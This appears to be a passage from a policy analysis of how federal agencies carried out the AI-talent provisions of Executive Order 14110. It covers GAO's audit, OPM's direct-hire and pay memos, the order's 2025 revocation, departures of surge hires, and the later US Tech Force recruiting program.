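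There is no clear record of the fourth action, a continuing forum for AI professionals across agencies. The task force did not mention one in its report, and OPM did not include one in its November list of achievements. Neither the Tech to Gov working group, which dealt with hiring, nor the Chief AI Officer Council, which was for senior officials, filled that role. OPM found that many agencies had formed their own internal groups to share information about AI. It also held a one-day summit on AI in personnel work, which drew over 200 people from more than 40 agencies and their components, but the summit was for personnel leaders and other officials rather than a continuing forum for AI staff.

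## Were the other duties carried out, and what outlasted the order?

GAO's September 2024 audit is the best independent evidence on section 10.2. GAO selected 13 requirements from Executive Order 14110 that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Seven came from section 10.2: the priorities, the task force, the recruitment plans and the first four of OPM's nine duties. GAO rated all 13 "fully implemented" as of June 2024.

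### How much the rating proves

GAO compared the wording of each requirement with agency documents, such as memos and fact sheets, and interviewed the officials responsible. It counted a requirement as fully implemented if the evidence satisfied the whole text. This is a fair way to check compliance, but loosely worded requirements passed easily. Section 10.1, for example, required the board that funds federal technology projects to consider prioritizing AI. GSA officials told GAO that the board had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. GAO accepted that account, along with the board's later call for AI proposals, as evidence of full implementation.

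Lateness did not lower the rating either. GSA had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing AI tools in the security approval of cloud services. It did so on June 27, five months late, and still got the top rating. OPM met two early deadlines in Section 10.2, issuing its hiring memo and its pay memo on the days they were due.

The audit left out half of the section 10.2 duties that had deadlines, because they were due in April 2024 or later. It also left out the duties without deadlines, including agencies' duties to use their own hiring powers and train their staff. GAO concluded that OPM was "better positioned" to meet critical hiring needs, but it did not measure whether hiring became faster or agencies' work with AI improved.

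### The priorities that OSTP and OMB chose

OSTP and OMB told GAO that they had picked three priority areas for recruitment:

- *Using AI in government*, which meant finding, testing and launching ways for AI to improve public services.
- *Regulating AI*, which meant making and enforcing policies to protect rights, safety and privacy.
- *Strengthening AI research and development*, which meant building infrastructure and overseeing federal research.

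They also listed more specific activities: AI safety and security; equity, civil rights and privacy; and responsible use of AI by agencies. They said the bodies named in the order had approved the list by December 12, 2023, two days before the deadline. The skills they most wanted included testing and auditing AI models, evaluating models' emerging capabilities, building prototypes and recruiting technical staff. They also wanted experts in "trust and safety", the field that deals with the abuse of online services.

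The interest in testing models and enforcing rules fits subsection (a), which dealt with AI's risks. But the priorities are so broad that almost any federal AI job would fall under one of them. A manager with money for only one hire could not have used the list to choose between a safety tester and a chatbot developer.

OSTP and OMB mostly named existing programs as the faster hiring routes: USDS, the two GSA fellowships and xD, a technology team at the Census Bureau. By February 2024, the ai.gov/apply page had directed about 2,300 applications to these four programs. But most of the planned hiring was in other agencies, which needed OPM to change the rules.

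### Direct hire and temporary posts

OPM's memo of December 29, 2023 gave agencies direct-hire authority for AI jobs in the four occupations listed in the order. Agencies across the government could already use direct hire for computer scientists in cybersecurity, and the memo extended this to AI. The authority runs to the end of 2028 unless OPM ends it sooner.

The order had asked OPM to review every General Schedule grade, but the authority covers only GS-9 to GS-15. People with just a bachelor's degree usually start at GS-5 or GS-7, so agencies had to hire new graduates another way. OPM also defines AI work narrowly. A program analyst hired under the authority must help to design and develop AI systems, so it does little to help agencies hire AI-enabling talent.

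The same memo let agencies make temporary Schedule A appointments to carry out the order. These lasted one year and could be renewed once. Agencies could not use them for technical AI jobs, presumably because direct hire covered those. However, the task force told the president that the appointments could last up to four years. It may have confused them with fellowships under Schedule A(r), which have a four-year limit.

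According to the task force, agencies used direct hire for about 30 percent of the AI and AI-enabling jobs they advertised after the order. Not all of this was due to the order, because agencies could already use direct hire for data scientists and operations researchers, two of the six occupations the task force listed as newly covered.

### Shared recruitment, pay and skills

For the pooled hiring action, ten experts from nine agencies worked out which skills a data scientist needed and how to assess them. OPM posted the joint job announcement in January 2024. GAO confirmed that OPM had involved experts and used skills-based assessments, as the order required, but did not report how many people the agencies hired.

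The pay memo of February 27, 2024 collected options that agencies already had, including bonuses for recruitment, relocation and retention, help with student loans, higher starting pay for unusually well-qualified people, and waivers of the usual limits on bonuses. It also covered telework and flexible schedules, which cost an agency less than a raise.

In spring 2024, OPM issued guidance on skills-based hiring and a list of the skills that AI jobs require. In a bulletin, OPM said it would judge success by whether more job postings used skills assessments, fewer relied on education, and managers were more satisfied with the results. Those are good measures because they concern what agencies do with the guidance. But when OPM listed its achievements that November, it gave no figures for any of these measures.

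OPM also surveyed federal civil engineers and their supervisors, and published a list of AI skills for that occupation. Agencies can choose whether to use the list. OPM counted nearly 18,000 participants from more than 100 agencies in 14 training sessions on AI basics. That is under 1 percent of the federal workforce, but the count excludes any courses that agencies ran themselves. OPM's list of achievements includes nothing about faster personnel vetting.

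The Defense Secretary's report on AI talent is harder to check because it was due too late for GAO's audit and the order did not require the secretary to publish it. The department was poorly placed to describe its own gaps, since as of August 2024 it had not carried out any of the three recommendations GAO made on its AI workforce in December 2023.

### New standards for executives, replaced before use

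OPM missed its October 2024 deadline to implement new qualifications for senior executives. It announced them on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office, and they were to take effect that July. *Update of the Senior Executive Service Executive Core Qualifications* (Shriver, 2025) described a year of work that included a survey with more than 2,600 responses and panels of executives from over 45 agencies.

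The review found considerable evidence that both data and AI skills mattered to executives, but OPM added only "data literacy" to the standards. It dropped "technical credibility" and kept a general standard on using technology.

On May 29, 2025, OPM (2025) replaced the January qualifications with a different set to carry out Trump's directives on federal hiring, and told agencies to switch by October 1. The January qualifications therefore seem never to have come into use. Had OPM met the original deadline, agencies would at least have used them for several months.

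### Revocation and what survived it

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. This ended the task force's mandate and every duty in section 10.2 that officials had not yet carried out, but it did not automatically cancel what they had already done under the order.

Three days later, Trump addressed those earlier actions in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder American "AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, where the law allowed. Faster hiring of AI engineers would probably not count as an obstacle to that goal.

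The direct-hire authority outlasted the order. In August 2026, OPM still listed it among the government-wide authorities, with the same grades and 2028 end date. In the December memo *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) reminded personnel chiefs that they could use direct hire for certain AI posts and pointed them to the same kinds of pay incentives as the 2024 memo.

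The authority lasted because it rests on a statute, not on the order. But OPM's entry still describes it as "in support of EO 14110", which is no longer in force. OPM can end the authority whenever it decides the critical need has passed, so a future director who wanted to withdraw it would have an easy argument. The temporary Schedule A posts were more vulnerable because their purpose was to carry out an order that agencies no longer had to follow.

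Executive Order 14179 also gave OMB 60 days to revise its March 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI, which had asked each agency to name an AI Talent Lead. Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, released the replacement on April 3, 2025, about ten days late. It told agencies to focus on recruiting people who had already designed, deployed and scaled AI systems. Biden's target had been broader, including civil-rights lawyers and recruiters.

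### The departures of 2025

By then, many of the people hired in the surge had gone. Citing several former federal officials, Bennett (2025) reported in TIME's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* that the new administration had quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 recruits. The officials attributed many of the losses to the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which fired hundreds of recent technology hires, took over USDS and closed a technology office at GSA.

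The only estimate of how many stayed comes from Angelica Quirarte, who joined the government in early 2024 and helped hire about 250 AI experts. She put the share still in federal jobs in April at about 10 percent, or roughly 25 people. Quirarte knew the group well, but she had left the government by then, having resigned 23 days into the new administration. The White House and OMB did not respond to Bennett's requests for comment.

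The losses were plausibly heavy. New federal employees normally serve a year's probation, during which agencies can dismiss them more easily, and many of the surge's recruits had been in their jobs for less than a year. Others had temporary posts. But Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, reported a record graduating class in July 2026. The fellowship lasts two years, so most of those fellows probably started in 2024, when the US Digital Corps planned to hire 52 people for the surge. If many of the 52 were in that class, Quirarte's 10 percent is too low, unless she left fellows out of her count.

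The true figure is hard to establish from personnel records because AI still has no job series of its own. Even if it is several times Quirarte's, the government lost much of the workforce it had just spent a year recruiting. Deirdre Mulligan told Bennett that the firings would also make other technologists hesitate to join. Mulligan, a former Biden official, was not a neutral observer, but her worry is reasonable because the surge had relied on the appeal of public service to make up for lower pay.

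The two GSA fellowships outlasted the order. GSA announced a new class of Presidential Innovation Fellows in April 2026, and some of their projects involve preparing staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs to use AI.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the administration began its own recruiting drive, the US Tech Force. OPM announced it with OMB, GSA and OSTP, all of which also had duties under section 10.2. They planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists for the first cohort, mostly early in their careers. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000.

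*US Tech Force*, an analysis by the law and AI think tank LawAI, explains how the program works. OPM advertises the jobs and assesses applicants. Agencies then choose people from a shared list, appoint them under Schedule A for one or two years, and pay them from their own budgets. About 30 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to help with training, nominate employees or consider fellows for jobs afterwards. Employees from these companies must take unpaid leave or resign but may keep unvested stock, which could create conflicts of interest.

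Hiring started slowly. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported that agencies received the first two lists, for software and data engineers, in March. According to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026), agencies had hired roughly 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On November 17, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, half the goal for the first cohort. Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach 1,000.

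In a June memo, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) counted 1,829 qualified technology candidates whom agencies could hire immediately through the Tech Force and similar programs, so a shortage of applicants does not seem to be the main problem. The delays came later in the process. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the cloud-security program at GSA, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was then temporarily put on leave.

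If Waterman is right, the administration already had a partial remedy. Direct hire does not involve veterans' preference, and agencies can use it for fixed-term jobs, so they could have used the 2023 authority to fill some of the Tech Force's AI posts. It would not have helped with ordinary software jobs or shortened security clearances, which LawAI estimates take two to six months or more for an average new hire.

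Like section 10.2, the Tech Force relies on pooled recruitment, Schedule A and agencies' existing budgets, but its design is much simpler, with a numerical target and one agency clearly in charge. Section 10.2 had no target and spread the work among more than half a dozen bodies. The simpler design makes it easier to see that the Tech Force is behind schedule. Section 10.2 was broader, covering lawyers and other AI-enabling staff, training for existing employees, and permanent jobs. The Tech Force's engineers leave after two years at most unless they find another federal post, so it may do less to build lasting expertise. The 500 people it has brought in are not directly comparable with the surge's 250, because the Tech Force recruits for software and data work of every kind.

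OPM has since extended the approach. It started a version for NASA in March 2026, and *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported on a defense version in June. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) noted that the Biden administration had also used multi-agency job postings and technology recruiting programs. In August, OPM went further than section 10.2 had by setting a government-wide goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

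### Federal AI staffing since the surge

Agencies' use of AI has meanwhile grown quickly. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* reported that the average large agency had 211 AI uses in 2025, up from 114 a year earlier, while the average small agency had five. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, which draws on agencies' inventories and interviews with technologists at eight agencies, lists a staff shortage among the obstacles to adoption. It also lists a risk-averse culture, trouble with procurement and funding, and low public trust. Recruitment alone would not fix these other problems.

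The government has posted more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and under 3 percent explicitly called for AI skills, according to TechRadar. Most of that period came before Biden's order, so the figure cannot show whether section 10.2 made a difference. It may also miss some AI jobs, because an agency can hire a statistician to work on AI without mentioning AI in the advertisement.

Agencies' future needs are also unclear. In *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (January 2026), the Partnership for Public Service urged Congress to make agencies list the AI skills and positions they will have to fill over the next two years. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress had already asked OPM for a similar two-year forecast.
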